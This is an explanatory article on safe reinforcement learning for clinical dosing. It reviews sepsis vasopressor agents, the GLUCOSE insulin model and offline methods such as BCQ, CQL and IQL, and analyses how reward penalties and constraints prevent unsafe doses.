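# Safe reinforcement learning for clinical decision support: penalties and limits on unsafe doses and treatments

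## How an agent learns a treatment policy, and why it can recommend unsafe doses

Safe reinforcement learning for clinical decision support is the study of how to train software to recommend treatments without recommending harmful ones. Decision support means the software advises and a clinician decides. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score of how things turned out, without anyone supplying the correct answers. It suits treatments that involve many decisions over time, such as repeatedly adjusting a drip, because nobody can say afterwards which dose would have been right at each hour, but the hospital knows whether the patient lived. However, an agent trained only on outcomes can settle on doses that no careful clinician would give.

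### Patients as states, doses as actions

Most research on learned dosing focuses on sepsis, an infection severe enough to make organs fail. Doctors track it with a few measurements. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and guidelines recommend a target of at least 65 mmHg. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The SOFA score adds up points for failing organs, so a higher score means a sicker patient. When blood pressure falls, clinicians mainly use intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They dose vasopressors in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), and norepinephrine is the usual first choice.

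Reinforcement learning treats the illness as a sequence of steps. At each step the patient is in a state *s*, which consists of the information in the record at that moment, such as blood pressure, lactate, age, and current drugs. The agent picks an action *a*, such as giving 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and 200 mL of fluid over the next four hours. The patient then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the course of treatment.

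Later rewards usually count for a little less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, a death three days away carries about 83% of its full weight. With γ = 0.5 it would carry almost none, and the agent would choose treatments based only on outcomes in the next few hours.

The quantity that the agent actually estimates is the value of an action, written *Q*(*s*, *a*): the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. The Bellman equation ties each value to the values one step later:

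$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Bigr]$$

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that a patient in state *s* who receives action *a* moves to state *s′*, and *R*(*s′*) is the reward on arrival. The value of a dose is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next dose, averaged over the ways the patient might respond. Once an algorithm has solved the equation for every state and action, the policy recommends the action with the highest *Q* in each state. Taking the maximum in this equation causes considerable problems, which are discussed below.

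An agent can learn a video game by trying moves and seeing what happens, but nobody can let a half-trained agent try vasopressor doses on patients. One alternative is to train the agent in a simulator. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) did this with a simulated sepsis patient, but the resulting policy can be no better than the simulated physiology. The more common approach is offline reinforcement learning, which uses records of past treatment. These records contain only what clinicians chose to do (their pattern of treatment is the behaviour policy) and what happened next, so the agent cannot test its own guesses.

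### The AI Clinician

Later systems followed the approach in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which is now mainly of historical interest. The study used 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours around the onset of each patient's sepsis into four-hour steps and recorded 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Two more states represented death and discharge.

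Vasopressors and fluids each had five dose levels, one for "none" and four for the quartiles of the doses clinicians had given, which made 25 possible actions. The top vasopressor level began at 0.45 µg/kg/min and the top fluid level at 530 mL per four hours. The system recommended the median dose within the level it chose, so it could not recommend more than the median of the top level. It received a reward only at the end of each patient's record, +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved for the best policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

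They then tested the policy against 79,073 admissions from a second American database. They estimated its median value at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment. The system would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the clinicians. These results came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from old records, and critics disputed the estimates within months. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. A later team, including several of the original developers, tested the system on predefined hazard scenarios and retrained it.

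### Four sources of unsafe advice

The easiest problem to underestimate is how little data there is for each combination of state and action. The AI Clinician's training set held 13,666 patients with roughly 14 steps each, or about 200,000 decisions. Spread evenly over 750 states and 25 actions, these would average about ten decisions per combination. Clinicians do not spread their doses evenly, so some combinations have hundreds of examples and others a handful.

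Suppose that, to keep the arithmetic simple, only one decision remains in some state, and every dose gives a true 70% chance of survival, worth 40 points on the AI Clinician's scale. A dose with hundreds of recorded patients will get an estimate close to 40. A dose with only five patients has about a one-in-six chance of showing five survivors and scoring a perfect 100. If the grid contains six such rarely used doses, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about two in three, and the "max" will pick it. Choosing the highest estimate therefore systematically favours overestimated doses. The Bellman equation then passes the inflated value back to every earlier state that leads there. An agent free to experiment would try the dose, see patients die and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the dose.

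The developers of the AI Clinician knew of the danger and restricted the system to actions that clinicians took fairly often. In defence of that design, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had chosen it. Some of those recommendations may improve on common practice, but the records alone give little help in telling them from treatments that looked good by chance. The problem gets worse when neural networks replace the table of counts, because a network produces a value for any dose, including doses that no patient in the records received.

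A reward that arrives only at discharge or death adds to the noise, because a single number, +100 or −100, is used to judge about 14 decisions. If a patient survives after one reckless dose and thirteen sensible ones, the agent also credits the reckless dose. With unlimited data this error would disappear, since reckless doses would appear more often in the records of patients who died, but with ten examples it may not. *TECM*, a 2025 paper on heparin treatment in sepsis, argues that medicine needs more than sparse rewards tied to the final result.

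One remedy is to reward progress during treatment, such as a rise in blood pressure or a fall in the SOFA score. Komorowski and colleagues considered this but chose to reward 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients". They pointed to trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but long-term survival got worse. The choice is between a survival reward, which measures the right outcome but gives the agent a weak signal, and intermediate rewards, which give a stronger signal that may be misleading.

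More data would not remove confounding. Sicker patients receive more drug and also die more often, so the drug looks deadlier than it is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Association between vasoactive drug use and 28-day in-hospital mortality*, found that the risk of death was 2.86 times as high in the patients who received the most vasoactive drug as in those who received the least. The drug itself is unlikely to have nearly tripled their risk. An agent can adjust for severity only as far as the state describes it, and 48 variables averaged over four hours miss much of what a doctor sees at the bedside. An agent misled by confounding recommends too little drug, which is also unsafe in septic shock.

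The bias can also run the other way, toward high doses. Auchet, Regnier and colleagues (2017) studied 106 patients on high-dose vasopressors in *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*, and reported that doctors had withheld or withdrawn care in 32 of 69 deaths. In the data, a withdrawal can look like a very ill patient whose vasopressor drops to zero and who then dies. An agent that treated stopping the drug as the cause of death would learn to continue very high doses. The AI Clinician's developers removed patients who fitted this pattern for that reason, but they could remove only the withdrawals their definition identified.

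The last source of bad advice is a reward that leaves out a known harm, which can happen even with perfect data and no confounding. Vasopressors narrow vessels throughout the body, including those that supply the fingers, feet and gut. Among their 106 patients, Auchet and colleagues recorded six with dead tissue in the fingers or limbs, four of whom needed amputations, and three more who lost blood supply to the bowel and died. A reward based only on survival accounts for the bowel deaths, but it gives the same +100 to a patient who recovers fully as to one who survives but loses a foot. Training on that reward therefore doesn't favor the lower of two doses that save equally many lives.

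### How often an unconstrained agent chose extreme doses

The AI Clinician's grid partly hid this problem because its top level capped the dose. Later systems dropped the grid. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, argued that coarse dose levels cause problems in both learning and evaluation, and built an agent that can recommend any dose on a continuous scale. It uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method in which one neural network proposes a dose and another estimates its value. Training shifts the first network towards whatever dose the second rates highest. If the second network overrates large doses that rarely appear in its training data, the first will learn to recommend them.

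In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) compared the vasopressor decisions of a DDPG agent with those of physicians. The agent's reward was based on the SOFA score and had no term for dose size.

| Vasopressor decision | Physicians | DDPG agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 µg/kg/min | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Change in dose above 0.75 µg/kg/min | 2.45% | 21.00% |

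The agent chose very high doses about three times as often as the physicians did, and made very large changes between steps more than eight times as often. It is clear enough that the agent made large changes more often, but the exact ratio in the second row is unreliable. A change of more than 0.75 must start or end at a dose above 0.75, and each such dose can be part of at most two changes. If 7.44% of doses are above 0.75, large changes should therefore occur in at most about 15% of steps, not 21%. Presumably the two percentages have different denominators.

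The 0.75 figure comes from a study by Auchet and colleagues of patients who had already needed at least 1 µg/kg/min for an hour or more. It was a cut-off for the average dose over the whole course of treatment. Patients who reached it had a 28-day mortality of 80.4%, against 35.4% for the rest. The cut-off predicted death with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 74%, but it does not show whether any single dose did harm. The corresponding cut-off for the highest dose a patient received at any point was 2.30. Auchet and colleagues thought that a short spell of very high doses in the first hours might even help, and the guidelines they worked from set no maximum. The study measured norepinephrine as its bitartrate salt, which is about twice as heavy as the base form, so a hospital that records the base would write 0.75 as something under 0.4.

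Even so, 0.75 µg/kg/min is well within the range used for rescue treatment. Bassi, Park and Azevedo (2013), in *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*, noted that clinical trials often define refractory shock, which does not respond to ordinary treatment, as a need for more than about 0.5 µg/kg/min, and that mortality at such doses generally exceeds 50%. They estimated that 6 to 7% of critically ill patients reach that stage. Physicians reserve these doses for patients in whom all other treatment is failing. The percentages in the table do not show whether the agent recommended its additional high doses for similar patients, or what those doses would have done, since nobody received them.

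The large changes are harder to justify. Clinicians titrate a vasopressor, adjusting the dose in steps and watching how blood pressure responds. A swing of 0.75 is larger than the entire dose that trials use to define refractory shock. A sudden increase of that size can restrict blood flow to the limbs and gut, and a sudden decrease can let blood pressure collapse. The agent's reward did not favor gradual dose changes over abrupt ones when the SOFA scores were the same.

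A good estimated outcome is weak evidence that an agent's doses are safe. Huang and colleagues concluded from an off-policy estimate that their DDPG-inspired agent matched the performance of clinicians. Such an average can look respectable even when a few per cent of the doses are indefensible, so someone also has to check the individual doses.

### Four kinds of response

Developers can penalise unsafe doses by subtracting an amount from the reward whenever the agent chooses one. This directly addresses the harm that the reward omitted, but someone must decide how many points to subtract for a threatened foot when death scores −100. The agent will also still choose an unsafe dose whenever it estimates, rightly or wrongly, that the dose will gain more reward than the penalty removes.

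Designers can instead limit unsafe doses by counting them separately from the reward and requiring the expected total to stay below a set limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the separate count the cost, and the limit the cost budget. The method avoids having to weigh the loss of a foot against a death, but someone still has to choose the budget. When Fang and colleagues tried fixed dose limits, the agent withheld the drug too much, and they propose learning the limits from clinicians' recorded decisions.

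Another approach is to let the agent depart from the behaviour policy only where the records can support a judgement. This aims to stop it from relying on runs of good outcomes that were due to chance, or recommending doses that nobody ever gave. Yan, Shen and colleagues warn in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that discouraging unfamiliar treatments one step at a time is not enough, because a series of familiar-looking doses can still lead the patient into a condition that the records barely cover. Staying close to the records also doesn't remove confounding, which is already present in them.

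Finally, developers can block unsafe doses with a fixed rule, such as an action mask, which removes forbidden doses from the agent's options whatever value the agent gives them. The rule stops only what its designers thought to forbid. Blocking is easy to combine with the other approaches, and a recent sepsis system shows why developers might do so. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, first trained an agent under limits drawn from clinical guidelines, but it still broke them 22.88% of the time in a benchmark built from MIMIC-III. With a filter that checked each recommendation before release, violations fell to 0.41%, and the filter changed about one decision in five.

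## Penalties for unsafe doses in the reward

To penalise unsafe doses, the developer picks a measure of harm, multiplies it by a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the reward at every step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - w\,h(s,a,s')$$

Here *r* is the original reward, *h* measures the harm, and the coefficient *w* sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of harm. The learning algorithm is the same, except that it maximises the total of *r′* instead of *r*.

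Developers have attached penalties to four things. A penalty on the patient's state, such as low blood glucose, applies once harm appears in the record, whatever caused it. A penalty on dose size applies immediately, before anyone knows whether the dose did harm, and even when the patient needed that dose. A penalty on the change in dose discourages abrupt swings, but the agent can only learn to avoid them if the state includes the previous dose. A terminal penalty applies once, when treatment ends badly, so the algorithm has to infer which earlier doses were responsible.

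### An insulin model for patients after cardiac surgery

Blood glucose often rises after heart surgery, even in patients without diabetes, and clinicians lower it with insulin. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which can disturb the heart rhythm, injure the brain or kill. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a system, GLUCOSE, to recommend hourly insulin doses for the first day after surgery. They used the records of 6,148 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, and kept 920 for testing. They then tested the system on 649 patients from eICU, a database that covers 208 American hospitals.

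An hour with a glucose level of *x* mg/dL earns +0.2 if *x* is in the target range, from 140 up to 180, and −1 if it is below 70 or has reached 220. Between those bands the reward follows two straight lines, one rising towards the target range and one falling away from it:

$$r_{\text{rising}}(x)=\tfrac{3}{175}\,x-2.2 \quad\text{(from 70 to 140)}$$

$$r_{\text{falling}}(x)=5.6-0.03\,x \quad\text{(from 180 to 220)}$$

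| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward for the hour |
|---|---|
| 45 | −1.00 |
| 69 | −1.00 |
| 100 | −0.49 |
| 120 | −0.14 |
| 160 | +0.20 |
| 200 | −0.40 |
| 230 | −1.00 |

The score is flat below 70 and above 220, so glucose levels of 45, 69 and 230 all score −1. But 69 is barely hypoglycaemic, 45 is an emergency, and 230 is harmful mainly if it persists. If only the next hour counts, a small dose that leaves a patient at 230 scores −1. A large dose with a 30% chance of reaching the target range and a 70% chance of dropping glucose to 45 has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.64, so the reckless dose gets the higher glucose reward. Including later hours would correct this only if the patient took longer to recover from 45 than from 230.

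GLUCOSE uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the spread of possible total rewards for each dose rather than only their average. Desman and colleagues chose it partly to capture rare events such as hypoglycaemia. But mild and severe hypoglycaemia receive the same reward, so even a perfect estimate of the spread would barely distinguish them.

Because of the slope between 70 and 140, a level of 100 also scores slightly worse than 200, even though 100 is within the study's range for appropriate control (70 to 180) and 200 is above it. This may be a deliberate margin against hypoglycaemia, since a patient at 100 has less room to fall.

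The developers then subtract a penalty for the dose itself, 0.001*a*², where *a* is the insulin dose in units per hour. They capped every dose at 10 units per hour, so the penalty never exceeds 0.1. At the average dose in the records, 2.2 units per hour, it is about 0.005. The penalty is quadratic, so doubling the dose quadruples it, although the paper describes it as "exponentially increasing".

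Even the maximum penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the reward a dose can gain. Raising an hour's reward from −1 to +0.2 adds 1.2 points, so on that hour alone the agent will choose the largest permitted dose if it raises the chance of that improvement by more than about 8 percentage points. The cap on doses is a firmer safeguard than the penalty. Desman and colleagues also wanted the penalty to encourage cautious adjustments, but it depends only on the size of the dose, so a jump from 0 to 5 units incurs the same 0.025 penalty as a fifth straight hour at 5 units.

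The GLUCOSE paper cites Wang and Gu (2024), *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for its penalty. Wang and Gu had reused a reward from Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*. Both of those studies trained agents on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and set the penalty at 0.1*a*², with a coefficient 100 times as large as the one in GLUCOSE. A step in the target range earned 10 points and a step outside it could lose 1, so the 2.5-point penalty for a 5-unit dose was 23% of the possible 11-point difference. In GLUCOSE, the penalty for the same dose is 0.025 out of 1.2, or 2%, which makes it about 11 times weaker relative to the rest of the reward. Because a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the whole reward, copying a coefficient from another paper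 can change that strength by accident.

Off-policy evaluation estimated GLUCOSE's total reward at 0.0 on the MIMIC-IV test patients, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians, and at −0.63 versus −1.02 on the eICU patients. With the study's discount factor of 0.67, a patient in the target range all day would score about +0.6, and a patient with a reward of −1 every hour would score about −3. The MIMIC-IV result is biased in the system's favor because the developers trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on those same test patients. They did not use the eICU patients to choose the model, and on those patients its advantage over the clinicians was 0.39, down from 1.29.

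For comparison, two endocrinologists wrote their own hourly doses for 20 patients. They could see the whole record, including the glucose levels that followed. On the MIMIC-IV patients, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. On the eICU patients, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two senior intensivists, who did not know where each plan came from, rated the system's plans at least as highly for safety as the human experts' plans. These results are encouraging, but 20 patients are too few to show how often a rare dangerous dose would occur.

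GLUCOSE recommended less insulin than clinicians gave when glucose was below 180, and more when it was above 200. In the 10% of test cases where they disagreed most, glucose averaged 142, and clinicians gave 5.9 units while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The glucose reward could produce this pattern by itself, since it starts to fall just below 140. The results do not separate its effect from those of the dose penalty, the cap, or the training method, which rated doses lower if they were rare in the records.

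### Penalising abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

A penalty on dose changes is more necessary for vasopressors than for insulin. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp change in dose acts almost at once, and a sharp rise can also disturb the heart rhythm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) identified the hazard of sharp dose changes in a learned policy four years before Fang and colleagues measured it in their DDPG agent.

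The researchers rebuilt an earlier sepsis agent that used the same kind of 25-action grid as the AI Clinician. For 35% of the 2,160 test patients, the agent recommended at least one single-step jump between no vasopressor and the median dose of the top level, 0.786 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had made such a jump for 2.6% of the patients.

Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the patient's state, and they added a penalty to the training loss, the measure of error that a neural network's training reduces. The new term was

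$$w\,\max(|\Delta|-0.75,\;0)$$

where Δ is the recommended dose minus the previous dose.

| | Clinicians | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump of 0.786 µg/kg/min | 2.6% | 35% | 7.87% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated total reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The jumps became much rarer but were still three times as common as under the clinicians. The agent's estimated advantage over the clinicians also fell by about three-quarters, from 3.74 points to 0.91. Part of this drop may be a real loss from more cautious dosing, but overestimates of the value of some doses may also have inflated the original advantage.

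The penalty does not apply to a jump from the lowest active dose to the highest. The median doses of the five levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so this jump is 0.746, which is 0.004 below the threshold. For a patient, it is practically the same as a jump that is penalized. The counts in the table also leave it out, although Jia and colleagues plotted each patient's largest change as well and found the new recommendations much smoother overall.

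It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to the improvement. Training adjusts a network's weights by small amounts in whichever direction reduces the loss. Because the recommended dose is one of five levels, a small adjustment almost never changes the dose or the penalty. The penalty as published therefore provides almost no guidance for adjusting the weights, unless the code handles it differently. The improvement may have come mostly from adding the change in dose to the state, but the study tested this addition and the penalty only together.

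With a penalty in the reward, the agent could also have learned to avoid situations in which it would later need a large jump, because the Bellman equation passes the penalty back to earlier steps.

### Coefficients that are too small or too large

The AI Clinician's reward scale runs from −100 to +100, so each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. If a developer subtracts 5 points for any vasopressor dose above some limit, the agent will exceed the limit whenever it estimates that the higher dose raises survival by more than 2.5 percentage points.

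That might be a fair exchange if the estimates were accurate. But in the earlier example, a rarely used dose truly worth 40 points can appear to be worth 100 by chance. A 5-point penalty is too small to offset this 60-point error, so the agent chooses the harmful dose for a benefit that does not exist.

A penalty above 60 points would stop the agent from choosing a high dose that only appears, by chance, to raise survival by 30 percentage points. But it would also withhold a high dose from a patient in refractory shock whose chance of survival really would rise from 20% to 50%, since that gain is also worth 60 points. No fixed coefficient can separate the two cases, because the estimated gain is the same in both. Developers have to improve the estimates or make the penalty depend on how ill the patient is. Adjusting the coefficient during training until expected harm falls below a set limit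 removes the need to guess it, but the same coefficient still applies to every patient.

Wang and Gu tested two insulin agents in simulation, and both undertreated by settling on the lowest dose. Almost all of the agents' test runs ended when glucose surged after a meal. Wang and Gu name the dose penalty as one reason for the low doses. They also suspect that even the largest permitted dose, 5 units, could not have prevented the surges, so the penalty may not have caused them.

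### Penalties that fall on the wrong dose

A penalty of the right size can still train the wrong behavior if the algorithm attributes it to the wrong decision. Dofetilide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, can itself trigger a fatal rhythm, so American regulators require three days of monitoring when a patient starts it. In *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide*, Levy, Biswas and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on records from 354 patients to choose whether to keep or lower each dose. The agent received −10 for the last dose before doctors stopped the drug and 0 for every other dose.

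Nearly all of the penalty fell on lowering the dose in patients late in the course who were mostly on a reduced dose already. For these patients, lowering the dose had a value of −2.26, compared with −0.23 for keeping it the same. Following these values would mean maintaining the dose in patients who were tolerating the drug badly. Lowering the dose probably scored poorly because doctors did it when the heart tracing already looked worrying, and later stopped the drug for the same reason. Levy and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign that treatment was likely to fail in such patients, and suggested stopping earlier or starting at a lower dose. Penalizing stopping is also questionable, since it can be the safe decision. The study did not examine whether patients suffered toxicity.

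Slow-acting drugs can cause similar errors without any confounding. Basu and colleagues point out that a drug takes time to reach its target and then keeps working long after the dose. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next (the Markov assumption). A state that records only glucose does not satisfy this assumption. Two patients at 160 mg/dL have the same recorded state even if one has no active insulin and the other has three recent doses still working, but another dose could be safe for the first and dangerous for the second. If glucose later falls below 70 mg/dL, the penalty follows the most recent action, which may have been to give no insulin.

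Basu and colleagues call this kind of problem a PAE-POMDP, short for prolonged action effect partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see everything that matters, in this case the drug still at work. Their remedy is to add an estimate of the remaining drug to the state. They assume that a fixed fraction ρ of it remains after each step, and that doses add up:

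$$e_t = \rho\,e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Wang and Gu used ρ = 0.95. At that rate, three doses of 3 units in a row leave an effective dose of about 8.6 units, and a dose of 1 unit at every step builds up to 20.

Basu and colleagues tested agents on one virtual patient, with doses from 0 to 5 units. A run ended with a penalty of 100 if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200. An agent whose state contained only glucose learned to lower high glucose quickly, but its runs then ended in hypoglycaemia. By the end of training, it gave 1 unit at every step. A second agent, whose state also included the effective dose, gave only 1-unit doses too but learned when to stop, and none of its ten test runs ended in hypoglycaemia. Both agents had the same reward and penalties, so the difference in their results came from the state.

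A third agent, with a memory of its last 15 doses, earned about as much total reward as the second but was less safe, because it often gave excessive doses after meals and caused hypoglycaemia. Basu and colleagues warn that they only observed the second agent's caution. Guaranteeing it would require explicit constraints.

The dose penalty gives little protection against drug build-up because it treats each dose separately. With 0.1*a*², a single dose of 5 units has a penalty of 2.5, while five doses of 1 unit have a total penalty of 0.5. The quadratic form therefore favours frequent small doses, which can still add up to an overdose. A penalty on the effective dose *e* would include the drug remaining from earlier doses.

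GLUCOSE deals with the problem partly through its state, which includes the previous four hours of glucose levels and how much glucose changed for each unit of insulin. But its discount factor of 0.67 per hour reduces the weight of a low glucose level four hours after a dose to a fifth of its full value.

### Why a safety penalty has to change the best policy

Adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such additions leave the best policy unchanged. The added reward must have the form

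$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a score. For a sepsis patient it could be the SOFA score with a minus sign, so that recovery earns points and deterioration loses them. Over a whole course of treatment the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero once treatment has ended, the additions sum to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on how ill the patient was at the start. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that an addition without this form will change the best policy in at least some decision problems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the guarantee for a potential that does not change over time.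 Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that do, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

The reward in the earlier sepsis agent that Jia and colleagues adapted shows how this can go wrong. One of its terms was a weight times tanh(change in lactate), where tanh flattens large changes so that none counts for more than 1. Suppose lactate rises by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. Ignoring discounting and the weight, the agent loses 1.0 for the rise and gains 4 × 0.76 = 3.0 for the falls, a net gain of 2 even though lactate is back where it began. Whether any dosing policy could exploit this depends on how lactate responds to treatment, but a potential-based reward would prevent it.

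A safety penalty must be able to change which policy is best, because developers add it when the policy that earns the most without it is unsafe. If GLUCOSE's dose penalty were potential-based, the best policy would recommend the same doses with or without it. The term 0.001*a*² depends on the dose, so it can change which dose is best. Some potentials also depend on the action, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that developers must remove them from the final *Q* values to keep the best policy unchanged, which would also remove the deterrent. Developers therefore cannot prove that a safety penalty is harmless to the original goal. Choosing its coefficient is a medical judgement about how much expected benefit to give up to avoid a given harm.

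## Keeping recommendations within what the records support

A safety penalty works only if the agent's estimates of benefit are roughly right. Those estimates are least reliable for out-of-distribution treatments, which clinicians rarely or never gave to similar patients. Several offline methods therefore keep recommendations close to the recorded treatments by removing unfamiliar doses, lowering their estimated value, or limiting how often the agent may recommend them.

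### How an untried dose gets a high value

A rarely used dose can look good by luck, and a neural network can make a dose that no patient received look good too. Suppose clinicians gave patients in some state 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the results were worth 40, 44 and 48 points on the AI Clinician's scale. A straight line through these results rises 4 points for every extra 0.1, so it predicts 76 points for a dose of 1.0. The line fits every record perfectly, but if the true value of that dose is −20, the prediction is 96 points too high.

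The agent then takes the maximum and recommends a dose of 1.0. The Bellman equation also passes the error back to earlier treatments. With γ = 0.99 and no reward in between, a treatment that leads to this state gets a value of about 75 when it should get at most 47.5, even if clinicians have given that treatment thousands of times. More training on the same records does not correct the error, because no record shows what happens after a dose of 1.0. A network may just as easily underrate an untried dose, but taking the maximum discards low estimates.

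An unrestricted agent can depart far from clinical practice. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained several agents on 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. One was a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which uses a second network to reduce overestimation of treatments' value but can still choose any treatment. It matched the doctor's choice at 1.5% of visits.

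### Three ways to restrict the maximum

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) limits the doses the agent can choose from. A separate model first learns the behaviour policy, and the agent then takes the maximum only over doses that clinicians plausibly would have given in that state. One version, for a fixed set of doses, removes any dose whose probability is below a set fraction of the most common dose's probability. If the fraction is 0.3 and clinicians chose the most common dose 60% of the time, the rule removes every dose they chose less than 18% of the time. In the norepinephrine example, it removes the dose of 1.0, and the maximum is 48. However, the rule also removes a dose that clinicians chose 5% of the time, even if hundreds of patients received it.

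Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every dose on the list but lowers the values of unfamiliar ones. Its training minimises the usual error in the Bellman equation plus a penalty:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu(a\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr)$$

*D* is the set of records, π<sub>β</sub> is the behaviour policy, and μ is a distribution that favours the doses with the highest current values. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, suppose μ puts all its weight on the dose of 1.0 and clinicians used the three recorded doses equally often. The bracket is then 76 − 44 = 32. Training can reduce this difference by lowering the value of the untried dose or raising the values of the recorded ones. The Bellman error keeps the recorded values near the observed results, but the records contain no dose of 1.0, so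 the penalty lowers the value there.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating untried doses during training. It replaces the maximum with a state value *V*(*s*), which it fits only to the doses in the records:

$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Bigl[\bigl|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\bigr|\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-V(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average, 44. With τ = 0.9, doses worth more than *V* count nine times as much as doses worth less, and the result is 46.9, close to the best recorded dose. The final policy imitates the clinicians' decisions and gives more weight to those with better estimated results. IQL still gives some credit to a rare dose that was followed by good results by chance, because that dose is in the records.

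### What conservatism did to diabetes treatment

Restricting recommendations to common treatments is a problem when the common treatment is often too weak. In the Singapore records, doctors made no change at 64.0% of visits, while the rarest of the 13 options accounted for 0.01%. They made no change at 51.2% of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that some of this was clinical inertia, a failure to step up treatment because of short consultations or limited expertise.

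They tried two ways to make CQL favor the usual choice less. One was to reduce α, and the other was to resample the training data until each option appeared equally often, which multiplied the frequency of the rarest option by 776. Resampling weakens CQL's penalty on rare treatments but adds no patients, so the data on the rarest option still come from about 130 visits, repeated many times.

| | Same choice as the doctor | Stepped up treatment when HbA1c was above target | Obeyed the rule for patients over 70 |
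|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| CQL, equal resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

The rule in the last column forbids starting a sulphonylurea, a drug that can cause hypoglycaemia, in anyone over 70. The team also checked three other guideline rules, which concerned kidney function and pancreatitis.

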